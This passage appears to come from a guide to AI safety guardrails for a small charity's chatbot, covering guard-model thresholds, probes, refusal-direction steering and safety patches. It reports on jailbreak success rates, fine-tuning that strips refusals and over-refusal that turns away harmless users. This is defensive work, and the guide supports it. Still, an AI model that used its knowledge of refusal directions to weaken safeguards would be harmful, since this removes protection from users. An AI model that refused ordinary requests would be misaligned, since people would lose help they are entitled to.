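If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.54, the score is 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would let the message through, and a threshold of 0.05 would flag it.

The input check avoids generating an answer that nobody should receive. The output check is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent questions, and to harmful questions that the input check missed. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) add a checkpoint for systems that can act, where software can limit an action before the model takes it. They also warn that running several checks in a row slows the service down.

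### The charity's false alarms

Suppose 1% of the charity's 2,000 daily messages are harmful, a higher rate than the one in 500 assumed earlier. Its guard catches 85% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 17 of the 20 harmful messages each day and misses three. It also flags about 40 of the 1,980 harmless messages, so staff get about 57 alerts a day, and only about 30% of them are right.

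That share is the filter's *precision*, and the share of harmful messages caught is its *recall*. If $p$ is the harmful share of all messages, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless messages flagged, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The charity gets 99 harmless messages for every harmful one, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the alerts, even though the guard isn't especially bad. If only one message in 500 were harmful, the same guard would raise about as many false alarms but catch three or four harmful messages a day, and its precision would drop to 8%.

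The input filter is still worth having. The model complied with 38% of harmful requests in the first test, so without the filter it would give about eight harmful answers a day. With the filter, only three harmful requests a day reach the model, and at the same rate it would comply with about one of them. The true number may be higher, because requests that get past the filter may also be more likely to get past the model's refusals.

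Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. The middle row below shows the guard just described, and the other two are invented to show the pattern. Staff spend three minutes on each alert.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 95%, flags 8% of harmless messages | 19 | 1 | 158 | 11% | 8.9 hours |
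| Middle: catches 85%, flags 2% | 17 | 3 | 40 | 30% | 2.8 hours |
| High: catches 60%, flags 0.3% | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67% | 0.9 hours |

Reviewing messages at the low threshold would take more than one person's working day, at an organisation with 12 staff. The high threshold misses eight harmful messages. The charity could instead use two thresholds, blocking the 18 messages above the high one and sending the 39 between the high and middle ones to staff. It could give a phone number for anyone blocked by mistake. This would take staff about two hours a day and wrongly block six people instead of 40.

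The right threshold also depends on the harm. Suppose the score were a true probability, a missed harmful message cost $H$, and a false alarm cost $C$. Flagging would then be worthwhile whenever

$$s > \frac{C}{C + H}.$$

If missing a suicidal tenant is 50 times as bad as alerting staff unnecessarily, the threshold should be about 0.02. For mild rudeness it could be 0.9. Guard scores are seldom true probabilities, so the charity has to set its thresholds by testing them on its own labelled messages. Even so, using one threshold for every harm makes little sense, because missing some harms is much worse than missing others.

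### Choosing among the open guards

Researchers usually rank guards by *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 depends heavily on what share of the test messages are harmful. With the same error rates, the charity's guard would have an F1 of about 91 out of 100 on a test where half the messages are harmful, but 44 in the charity's own inbox. A published F1 can help compare guards on the same test, but it doesn't predict how many alerts will be right in use.

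*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) gives F1 scores for a range of open guards on five tests of harmful prompts. The memory column below is calculated at two bytes per weight and excludes the extra memory a running model needs.

| Guard | Weights | Memory for the weights | Average F1 on five tests | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
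| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 4 GB | 9.9 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 18 GB | 70.0 | 67.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 16 GB | 79.9 | 53.1 | 79.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 14 GB | 84.0 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 1 billion | 2 GB | 83.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 16 GB | 84.4 | 78.8 | 72.0 |
| CoLaGuard | 8 billion | 16 GB | 84.2 | 75.3 | 73.5 |

The averages probably overstate the performance of GuardReasoner and of CoLaGuard, the guard Sai and colleagues built, because both were trained on data from the same collections as three of the five tests. Llama Guard 3 beat both on the other two. The messages a charity receives may not resemble those in any of the five tests.

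GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. CoLaGuard trains on similar written reasoning but replaces it with six internal steps when it runs. According to its developers, this makes it 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner and cuts token use by a factor of 22.4, at almost the same average F1. WildGuard gives a label without writing out any reasoning and is only 0.4 points behind the larger GuardReasoner. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) also point out that reasoning guards don't consistently beat simpler ones.

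Small differences in F1 may mean very little, because some of the test labels are wrong. Avinash and colleagues used a large model to recheck the labels in public safety datasets, and people audited samples of the results. The model disagreed with about 21% of the labels. Nearly all the changes to text labels were from unsafe to safe, often because the original labels relied on keywords. The true error rate may be lower, since the large model also makes mistakes and the team was building a commercial guard, but even half that rate would be much larger than a one-point difference in F1.

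### Guards that apply the deployer's own policy

A guard model's fixed categories are unlikely to include errors such as giving the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard, lets the deployer write the policy. In the test set-up described in *OwlSight* (2026), the policy goes directly into the guard's system prompt. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is less flexible but accepts a custom category in its standard template.

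The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has 21 billion weights, according to *FinVault* (2026), a test of financial agents. Using only 3.6 billion of them for each token makes it faster, but all 21 billion still have to be in memory, where they take 42 GB at two bytes each, or about 10.5 GB if compressed to half a byte each. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, which take 24 GB at two bytes each.

In *FinVault*'s set-up, gpt-oss-safeguard produces written reasoning, a verdict and a list of the rules that the text broke. The list is useful to a reviewer, but the verdict has no score to compare with a threshold, so a deployer who wants fewer false alarms may have to reword the policy and test it again.

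OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, and for deployers with too few examples to train their own classifier. All three conditions apply to the charity. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) also offers ready-made policies that deployers can start from if their services have teenage users.

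Accuracy is low. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that on OpenAI's own test with several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested policies whose rules can depend on one another. When given only the relevant rules, the larger model averaged 52.4, the smaller one averaged 44.5 and OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5 averaged 55.5. All three scored below 33 on the hardest of the three levels. The gpt-oss-safeguard models did much worse when they had to find the relevant rules in the full policy. The charity would therefore do better with several short policies than with one long policy full of exceptions, though each extra policy means another check.

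A guard can also miss more unsafe cases under one policy and raise more false alarms under another. *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces an 8-billion-weight guard for policies that users write themselves, reports GPT-5.2's results on two tests with such policies. GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of unsafe cases in the first test, but 31% of its alerts were wrong. In the second, it caught 74.9%, and 11% of its alerts were wrong. *AdaGuard*'s own model had higher accuracy on the first test, while GPT-5.2 had a higher F1 on the second. The charity could not tell from either result which model to use with its own policy.

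### Delay and memory

Islam and Surdeanu compared guards processing one prompt at a time on an Nvidia H100, an expensive data-centre chip. Llama Prompt Guard 2 took about 9 milliseconds per prompt and used 1.0 GB of memory in its smaller version and 1.9 GB in its larger one. The smallest Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma models took 59 and 58 milliseconds, but those two figures came from another team's tests on the same type of chip.

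The fast guards in this comparison are poor at recognising harmful prompts. Prompt Guard 2 had an F1 between 8 and 41 on three tests, partly because Meta designed it to detect jailbreaks and planted instructions, so it can't be the only filter. The small Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 47 to 50, compared with about 77 for the version with 8 billion weights. The ShieldGemma version with a 58-millisecond delay had an average F1 of 9.9 in the table above. Combining the delay of one version with the accuracy of another would make a guard look better than it is.

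The copied figures are also inconsistent. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning and has up to 8 billion weights, yet it is listed at 27 to 36 milliseconds, faster than the small Llama Guard. The teams may have grouped prompts differently, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

Islam and Surdeanu's own guard may suit modest hardware better. The middle version has 86 million weights, takes 8.3 milliseconds and uses 1.7 GB. After training on one dataset, it had an F1 of 87 on similar prompts, and 76 and 68 on two other tests. It also marks the words that led to its classification, which could save reviewers time.

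Uber's figures come from a system built for heavy traffic. During model selection, its chosen guard, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took a median of 95 milliseconds per check. A much smaller model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate messages. Uber then rebuilt the software that runs the guard and cut the median to between 19 and 25 milliseconds on a single accelerator of unspecified type, at 5 to 50 requests a second. Nine in ten checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. These times exclude delays from the network and the rest of the application.

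This was possible for three reasons. The guard outputs a single token. About 93% of its input is the same policy text every time, so the system can reuse most of the calculation. Uber also rejects inputs over a set length, which make up 2.1% of its traffic.

The charity doesn't need any of this engineering. Checking each of its 2,000 daily messages twice, at 59 milliseconds per check, would take an H100 about four minutes. A computer ten times slower would take about 40 minutes. Fitting the guard into memory alongside the chatbot is harder, because the office has only one suitable machine.

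Written reasoning takes much longer. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model can be slow and costly to run on everything, and that a dedicated classifier may be more accurate on complex risks. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its own internal version assesses. The charity could do the same by running the first check at the low threshold and sending the 177 flagged messages to gpt-oss-safeguard. The pair would still miss any harmful message that the first check missed. If the second check kept 90% of the harmful messages it received and cleared three-quarters of the false alarms, the pair would catch about 17 harmful messages and raise 40 false alarms, the same as the middle threshold.

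OpenAI also runs some of these checks while the user is getting an answer, so it can step in later. This avoids the delay, but the user may have read the harmful part by then.

### Where filters fail

A guard can work as designed and still apply the wrong policy. *SafePro* (2026) tested guards on unsafe instructions given to AI agents doing professional work. Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9% of the instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% with a policy written for the test. The matching policy made a large difference, but the guard still missed about half. The charity's guard also can't recognise a wrong eviction deadline unless its policy includes the right one.

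Uber tries to find such mismatches by running each new policy in *shadow mode*, where the guard labels a sample of real messages but blocks nothing. The team then investigates cases where the new and current policies disagree. The charity could do the same for two weeks. It would also have to read some unflagged messages, because the ones the guard missed don't trigger alerts.

An overall score can hide weak coverage of a language. Suppose the guard catches 90% of harmful messages in English and 40% in Somali, and one harmful message in ten is in Somali. Its overall recall is

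$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85,$$

exactly the figure in the charity's calculation. Published tests give limited help here. Islam and Surdeanu evaluated their guard mainly in English. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* includes results in several languages, but they come from ordinary chat and don't directly measure how well the model applies a supplied policy. The charity should translate its test requests into the languages that its tenants use and look at each result separately.

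Harm can also build up over several turns that are each acceptable alone. A guard that receives only the latest message is unlikely to detect this. Pal and colleagues don't claim to protect against such conversations and leave checks on whole conversations to future work. Sending the guard the full conversation each time helps, but the amount of text it must process grows quickly. For 20 messages of equal length, it processes 210 messages' worth of text instead of 20. The charity could check the full conversation every fifth message, or have staff check on anyone who has been writing for days, since a tenant who has confided in a chatbot for weeks needs a person's help in any case.

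AI systems that take actions need guards that judge each action in context. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested content guards on records of agents at work. In one test of individual actions, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of zero for spotting unsafe ones, and Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 26. Both did well on another test built around harmful tasks. A command to send a file can look ordinary even when it is unsafe, so a guard needs to know who asked for it and where the file is going. The paper's own guard model, with 4 billion weights, uses that context to check each action before it happens. In two simulated environments, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points.

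Some people disguise harmful requests, and some honest requests are ambiguous. Islam and colleagues argue that a guard which settles on one interpretation too early will either refuse harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Their guard therefore writes out the most plausible innocent and harmful interpretations before choosing between them, which uses extra tokens. An output check helps with disguised requests, because the reply may be plainly harmful even when the request wasn't.

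OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's combination of model training, blocking and monitoring as defence in depth. Two filters that each miss 15% of harmful messages would together miss only 2.25% if their mistakes were unrelated. But two guards trained on similar data will probably miss many of the same messages, so the charity would gain more from pairing a guard with a rate limit or a member of staff than from adding a second guard. Deployers with access to the model's activations could also pair a guard with a detector that reads them.

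## Reading and steering the model's internal state

A guard model uses only the text of a message. The housing charity runs its chatbot on its own computer, so it can also use the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing each reply. Activations often differ between harmful and harmless requests, even in a model that complies with both. A small classifier can detect that difference, and steering can increase it so that the model refuses more often.

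### How to find a safety direction

A language model passes text through a stack of *layers*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32, and each produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. The model uses the list for the last token of the prompt to calculate the first word of its reply, so anything that makes it more likely to start with "Sure" or "Sorry" must affect those numbers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, use them to calculate a *safety direction* in four steps:

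1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts (they used 64 of each).
2. Run every prompt through the model and save the last token's activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations of each group.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and divide the result by its own length.

If $\mu$ stands for a group's average, the direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

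The method involves no training, and a computer that can run the chatbot should get through 128 short prompts in minutes.

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two groups, including irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues took harmful prompts from a list of commands and harmless ones from a list of factual questions, so part of their direction may simply separate commands from questions. The charity would do better to pair each harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it, as it did in its first test.

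### Steering and its strength

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $h'$ is the new one, and $\alpha$ is a strength that the deployer chooses. Adding a direction that points towards harmful prompts gives the later layers activations like those of a more harmful request, which a model with safety training tends to refuse.

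Suppose a model had only two numbers per token instead of 4,096. Harmful prompts average $(5, 5)$ and harmless ones average $(2, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A prompt's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmless average scores 2.0 and the harmful average scores 7.0. For simplicity, assume that the model refuses any prompt that scores above the midpoint, 4.5.

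A jailbreak with activations $(4, 1)$ scores 3.2, so the model complies. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives

$$h' = (4, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, 2.6),$$

which scores 5.2, and the model refuses. But the tenant who wants to change the locks because of a violent former partner might have activations $(3, 1.5)$. Her question scores 3.0 without steering and 5.0 with it, so the model now turns her away too. A strength of 1.4 would put the jailbreak at 4.6 and the tenant at 4.4, but with a margin that thin, the next two messages could easily fall on the wrong sides.

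A real model has no such fixed line. A very large $\alpha$ can also push the activations so far from their usual range that the replies stop making sense.

Wang and colleagues reduce the harm to ordinary users with a *gate*, which switches steering on only if the prompt's score is above a threshold. In the example, a gate with a threshold of 3.1 would switch steering on for the jailbreak but not for the tenant's question. The gate is a simple detector, so its mistakes matter as much as a guard model's.

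### Probes as a cheap alternative to a guard model

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The software can then block the message, route it elsewhere or turn on steering. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (September 2026), trained probes with 12.6 million weights on the last token's activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared their results with guard model scores published in other papers. The memory column below assumes two bytes per weight.

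| Detector | Weights | Memory | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12.6 million | 25 MB | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 14 GB | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 16 GB | not reported | 77.3 |
| BeaverDam | 7 billion | 14 GB | 89.9 | not reported |

A guard model with 8 billion weights needs about 64,000 times as many calculations as the probe to check a prompt of 100 tokens. At two calculations per weight, the probe needs about 25 million for the whole prompt, while the guard needs 16 billion for each token, or 1.6 trillion in total. The probe ran in under a millisecond, while the chatbot's own reply typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The probe's figures count only the work it adds, because the chatbot has to process the prompt anyway.

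The accuracy comparison is less convincing. Khatri and colleagues trained their probes on examples from the same collections they used for testing, which gave the probes an advantage over any guard that hadn't trained on them. The tests also differ, since BeaverTails covers harmful replies and AEGIS 2.0 covers harmful prompts. On a third collection, WildJailbreak, the probe had an F1 of 99.1, but the team left out the jailbreaks and kept only plainly worded requests. The study therefore offers little evidence about disguised requests. It also covers only one model.

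The charity's chatbot derives from the same model, but the volunteer's fine-tuning and compression have changed its activations, so the charity would need to train its own probe on labelled messages. It might also get too many false alarms. If half of the AEGIS prompts were harmful, the probe's precision and recall on them would mean it flags about 13% of harmless prompts. At that rate, if 20 of the charity's 2,000 daily messages were harmful, the probe would catch 16 and raise about 267 false alarms. Twelve staff can't review that many, but the probe takes little compute, so it could still serve as a first check before a guard model.

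### Nine models with a direction of their own

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, tested steering on nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. They mixed the harmful and harmless prompts and found the line along which the activations varied most, instead of subtracting averages. That line will usually run between the two groups, but this isn't guaranteed.

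They then kept the largest 5% of the numbers in the direction and set the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changes about 205 of the 4,096 numbers at each steered layer. Changing all of them made the replies to harmless prompts much worse, while changing only 0.5% did little for safety.

The table shows their results converted to attack success rates. The last column gives the share of ordinary prompts on which the steered model's reply beat the original's, so 50 means no change. The table omits Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B because their published figures are identical in almost every cell, which is probably an error.

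| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Win rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 46.8% | 20.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 44.7% | 4.5% | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6% | 0.0% | 53.5 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8 |

Steering nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama-3-8B but left more than half of them working on its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B. A good result on one model is evidently a poor guide to results on the next version. Another defence, which rewords the prompt several times and combines the answers, did better on Llama-3.1-8B, with an attack success rate of 13.4%, but its win rate was only 26.6.

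The win rates don't rule out over-refusal, because they come from ordinary prompts rather than harmless requests that sound dangerous. Shen and colleagues warn that a higher $\alpha$ can make a model refuse borderline requests.

All nine models had already had safety training, so steering strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. A poorly aligned model may never have learned to refuse, in which case a direction taken from it can mark a request as harmful without leading to a refusal. Wang and colleagues found this problem when they steered poorly aligned models with directions taken from those same models.

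### Borrowing a direction from a safer relative

InferAligner steers a model using a direction from a better-aligned model built from the same base. The experiments used versions of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, fine-tuned separately on finance, medicine and mathematics. A gate decided when to steer, using a direction from each fine-tuned model to recognise harmful requests. The steering direction came from Llama-2-Chat, Meta's safety-trained version of the same model.

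| Fix | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6–38.4% | 21.4–48.2% |
| Instructions to put safety before helpfulness | 7.5–21.3% | 4.2–25.8% |
| 100 safety examples added to the fine-tuning | 0–0.7% | 0.6–14.0% |
| InferAligner | 0% | 0–0.2% |

Each range covers the three fine-tunes. InferAligner left their accuracy on finance, medical and maths questions unchanged, while the 100 safety examples lowered accuracy by more than two points in medicine and maths. With InferAligner, LLaVA, a model that accepts images, refused all 100 harmful requests in a test that combined pictures with text.

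Results in daily use would probably be worse. The harmful test requests came from the same list as the prompts used to find the direction, and Wang and colleagues used 40 of the test requests to choose the steering strength. The accuracy tests contained only plainly harmless requests, so they couldn't show whether the gate would block the tenant's request about locks.

Much of the protection may come from the gate. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler version that sends a standard refusal whenever the gate opens, and say it has a similar effect. With steering, the model also explains its refusal, which is pleasant for the user but hardly essential. A deployer who can read activations but not change them could therefore get most of the benefit.

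In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduce SafetyLock, a method designed to reuse one set of directions on every fine-tune of a model. It works on *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. SafetyLock trains a simple classifier on each head to distinguish between paired safe and unsafe replies. For Llama-3-8B, it keeps the 24 heads with the most accurate classifiers and calculates a direction for each by subtracting the average for unsafe replies from the average for safe ones. Preparing the directions takes two to ten minutes for the original model, and applying them to a fine-tune takes less than a hundredth of a second.

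Zhu and colleagues tested SafetyLock on fine-tuned versions of three models, the largest with 123 billion weights. Some were fine-tuned on openly harmful text and others on ordinary instructions. In the models fine-tuned on harmful text, the share of harmful replies fell from 60% to below 1%, while the share of harmless requests that got an answer fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Zhu and colleagues also report that attack success fell from 54.24% to 0.03%, but they measured this by searching the replies for set phrases. When Wang and colleagues checked automatic judges against human labels on 120 replies, phrase matching was right at most 78% of the time.

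SafetyLock did much worse when another team tested it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, applied it at one fixed strength to eight publicly available derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. All scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Measure | Without SafetyLock | With SafetyLock |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| Safe replies to requests for help with cyberattacks | 56.1 | 60.7 |
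| Answers to harmless requests that can trigger refusals | 30.0 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 | 1.1 |

Han and Takahashi were promoting a competing method, and they didn't tune SafetyLock's strength for these models. The three language models that judged the replies all agreed on only 22.4% of the items, so the smaller differences mean little. Models with a billion weights also do badly on the knowledge tests to begin with. Still, the fall from 30.0 to 16.2 is large, and it concerns harmless requests of the kind a housing charity needs to answer. The SafetyLock team ran the original tests on fine-tunes it had made itself, so the second set of results is a better guide for a deployer with a stranger's fine-tune.

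### When a direction stops fitting

A direction found in one model seldom works in a model from a different family. Each model learns its own way of representing concepts in its activations, and the activation vectors may differ in length. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so a direction found in the parent is much more likely to work in it.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's ability to recognize dangerous requests mostly intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B that lost many of their refusals after further training on just 100 ordinary examples. Forcing every reply to begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must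 have kept some of that information.

But the direction itself can turn during fine-tuning. Researchers measure this with the *cosine* of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked three models and found clear drift in all of them. The drift was fastest at the start of training and strong in the layers closest to the output. Zhu and colleagues had reported almost no change in Llama-3-8B, but their most detailed analysis covered only one attention head.

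Han and Takahashi found cosines from 0.18 to 1.00 between the parent's direction and the fine-tune's own among derivatives of the small Llama model. At 0.18, moving the activations two units along the parent's direction moves them only 0.36 units along the fine-tune's own. The rest of the movement is perpendicular to the fine-tune's direction and may damage ordinary replies. A deployer can't simply raise $\alpha$ to compensate, because that also increases the unwanted movement.

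The cosine is still a poor basis for deciding whether to use a fix. In Han and Takahashi's tests, it didn't reliably predict how much safety a fine-tune had lost or how much it would gain from their adapter, which stores a direction as a change to the weights. One fine-tune with a low cosine gained 6.5 points on average across their four measures, while another with a cosine near 1 gained 0.1. The charity would learn more by sending its 100 test requests once with steering on and once with it off.

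The best layer for steering can also change after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took a refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat and applied it to a medical fine-tune, at the layer where the fine-tune's own refusal direction was found. The success score of GCG, an automated jailbreak, fell from 31 to 4, but another attack measure rose from 1.4 to 2.8.

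Subtracting averages also works much better for some behaviours than for others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a trained shift of the activations with directions found without training, across nine behaviours and 18 models. The trained shift scored 0.68 overall and the best untrained method 0.17. The two were almost equal for writing in bullet points, at 0.89 and 0.88, but the untrained directions had no benefit for answering in French. Refusal was not one of the nine behaviours, though the InferAligner and *Jailbreak Antidote* results suggest that it is one of the easier cases. A deployer who wants to steer a model's tone or its treatment of vulnerable users shouldn't expect the same success.

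### A detector built for each fine-tune

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, July 2026) attaches a small corrective network to each fine-tuned model instead of relying on an old direction. The network reads activations from several layers and scores every prompt. The software refuses prompts with a high score and lets the fine-tuned model answer the rest as usual, so the method is closer to a large probe than to steering. The network adds 3 to 4% more weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, it needs about half a gigabyte of memory at two bytes per weight, compared with 24 GB for Llama Guard 4.

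Unusually, a second network, the *hypernetwork*, calculates the corrective network's weights in one pass from the fine-tuned model's average activations on 50 prompts from that model's subject area. With only ten prompts, the resulting corrective network blocks too many harmless requests.

The team tested HyperSafe on 12 fine-tunes of Qwen2-7B and 12 of Llama-3-8B, none of which were used to train the hypernetwork. Average harmful response rates fell from 19–31%, depending on the model and the test, to below 1%. Average accuracy on the fine-tunes' own tasks fell by less than a percentage point, from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. A few fine-tunes lost more accuracy, including a Llama fine-tune that sorts news stories, which fell from 94.1% to 90.6%.

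HyperSafe also did better than Llama Guard 4 on two tests that were new to both, missing almost no harmful prompts while Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% and 6.7%. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 4 missed 53.6%, but HyperSafe had trained on other prompts from that collection, so the gap there is less informative. These tests consisted mainly of direct requests, so they don't establish how HyperSafe would handle clever jailbreaks. It's also unclear how it would handle harmless questions that sound dangerous, because the accuracy tests contained few of them.

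Protecting each new fine-tune takes almost no work, but someone has to train the hypernetwork first. For each parent model, Aliev and colleagues made 18 fine-tunes, trained a corrective network for each one, and then trained the hypernetwork on the results. The charity can't do that, but a host that serves hundreds of Llama fine-tunes could, and it could spread the cost over its customers.

### What a deployer needs

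Probes and steering need access to the model's activations, and having the weights doesn't guarantee it. Some programs that run models are built for speed and don't let users read or change activations during a request, so the charity would have to adapt its software or switch to another program. A probe or steering direction prepared on the full-precision model may also work less well on the compressed copy.

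Steering may reduce the charity's 19 dangerous answers, but it won't correct a wrong eviction deadline. If the charity tries steering, it should start at a low strength, add a gate, and count refusals among its 50 harmless test requests each time it raises $\alpha$.

Knowing how a model represents refusal can also help people weaken that refusal, so Han and Takahashi advise developers to control the release of safety directions.

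If the software can't steer a model while it runs, a deployer can sometimes write the direction into the weights once and then run the model as usual. One version of SafetyLock does this, but it applies the same steering strength to every message, harmless or not.

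## Small patches to the model's inputs and weights

Steering needs software that can change a model's activations during every request. A *patch* instead stores a correction in a file that the deployer loads with the model and can later remove. A learned prefix goes in front of the user's message, while an adapter adds a small set of weights to the frozen model. With weight arithmetic, the deployer subtracts the weights of a less safe model from those of a safer one and adds the difference to its own model's weights.

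The right patch depends on whether the model ever learned to refuse harmful requests. Some old models never did, while others were fine-tuned from a model that refused such requests and lost that behavior during fine-tuning. Researchers have mostly studied the fine-tuned models. As with steering, a patch that strengthens existing refusals may do little for a model that has none.

### Training a prefix

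A language model first converts every token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. A system prompt can only use the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary, but a learned prefix can contain any numbers, including ones that match no word. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained prefixes of 50 embeddings. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has

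$$50 \times 4{,}096 = 204{,}800$$

numbers, about 0.003% of the model's 6.7 billion weights. The patch file takes 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the model.

The training needs a second, safer model. In the first stage, the team sends prompts to the safer model, saves its replies, and adjusts the prefix until the old model tends to give the same replies. If $P$ is the prefix, $x$ a prompt, $y^*$ the safer model's reply and $\pi_M$ the old model's probability for each token, this stage minimises

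$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(P) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_M\left(y^*_t \mid [P; x],\, y^*_{<t}\right).$$

The loss is low when the old model, given the prefix and the prompt, assigns high probability to each token of the safer reply. Training changes only the numbers in $P$.

Imitation alone made the replies fluent but hardly less toxic. The second stage therefore uses *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply $y_w$ comes from the safer model and the rejected reply $y_l$ from the old one. The loss is

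$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(P) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta r)\right],$$

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_M(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_M(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{M+P}$ is the probability with the prefix loaded, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, usually 0.1 in these experiments. Suppose the prefix makes the safe reply four times as likely and the unsafe reply half as likely. Then $r = \log 4 + \log 2 \approx 2.08$, and the loss is about 0.59. A prefix that changed neither probability would have a loss of 0.69.

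Training on bad pairs would teach the wrong lesson, so the team filters them out. For toxicity, a scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1. The team keeps a pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.3 and the preferred reply scores no more than 0.5. For example, it drops a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.6 because even the better reply is too toxic. For harmful requests, it keeps a pair only if Llama Guard 3 labels the preferred reply safe and the rejected one unsafe.

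The results also depended on where training started. When it began from the embeddings of a plain safety instruction, 82% of toxicity prompts ended up with no toxic replies, compared with 34% when it began from random numbers.

### What the prefix changed

To test toxicity, Arif and colleagues generated 25 replies to each prompt with three models that had no safety modifications. A prompt counts as a failure in the table if any of its replies was toxic. To test harmful requests, they used models that had been fine-tuned on harmless instructions and that complied with about two-thirds of 320 test requests. The short instruction was a single sentence, such as "Generate safe responses."

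| Model and test | No fix | Short instruction | Prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, toxicity | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B, toxicity | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
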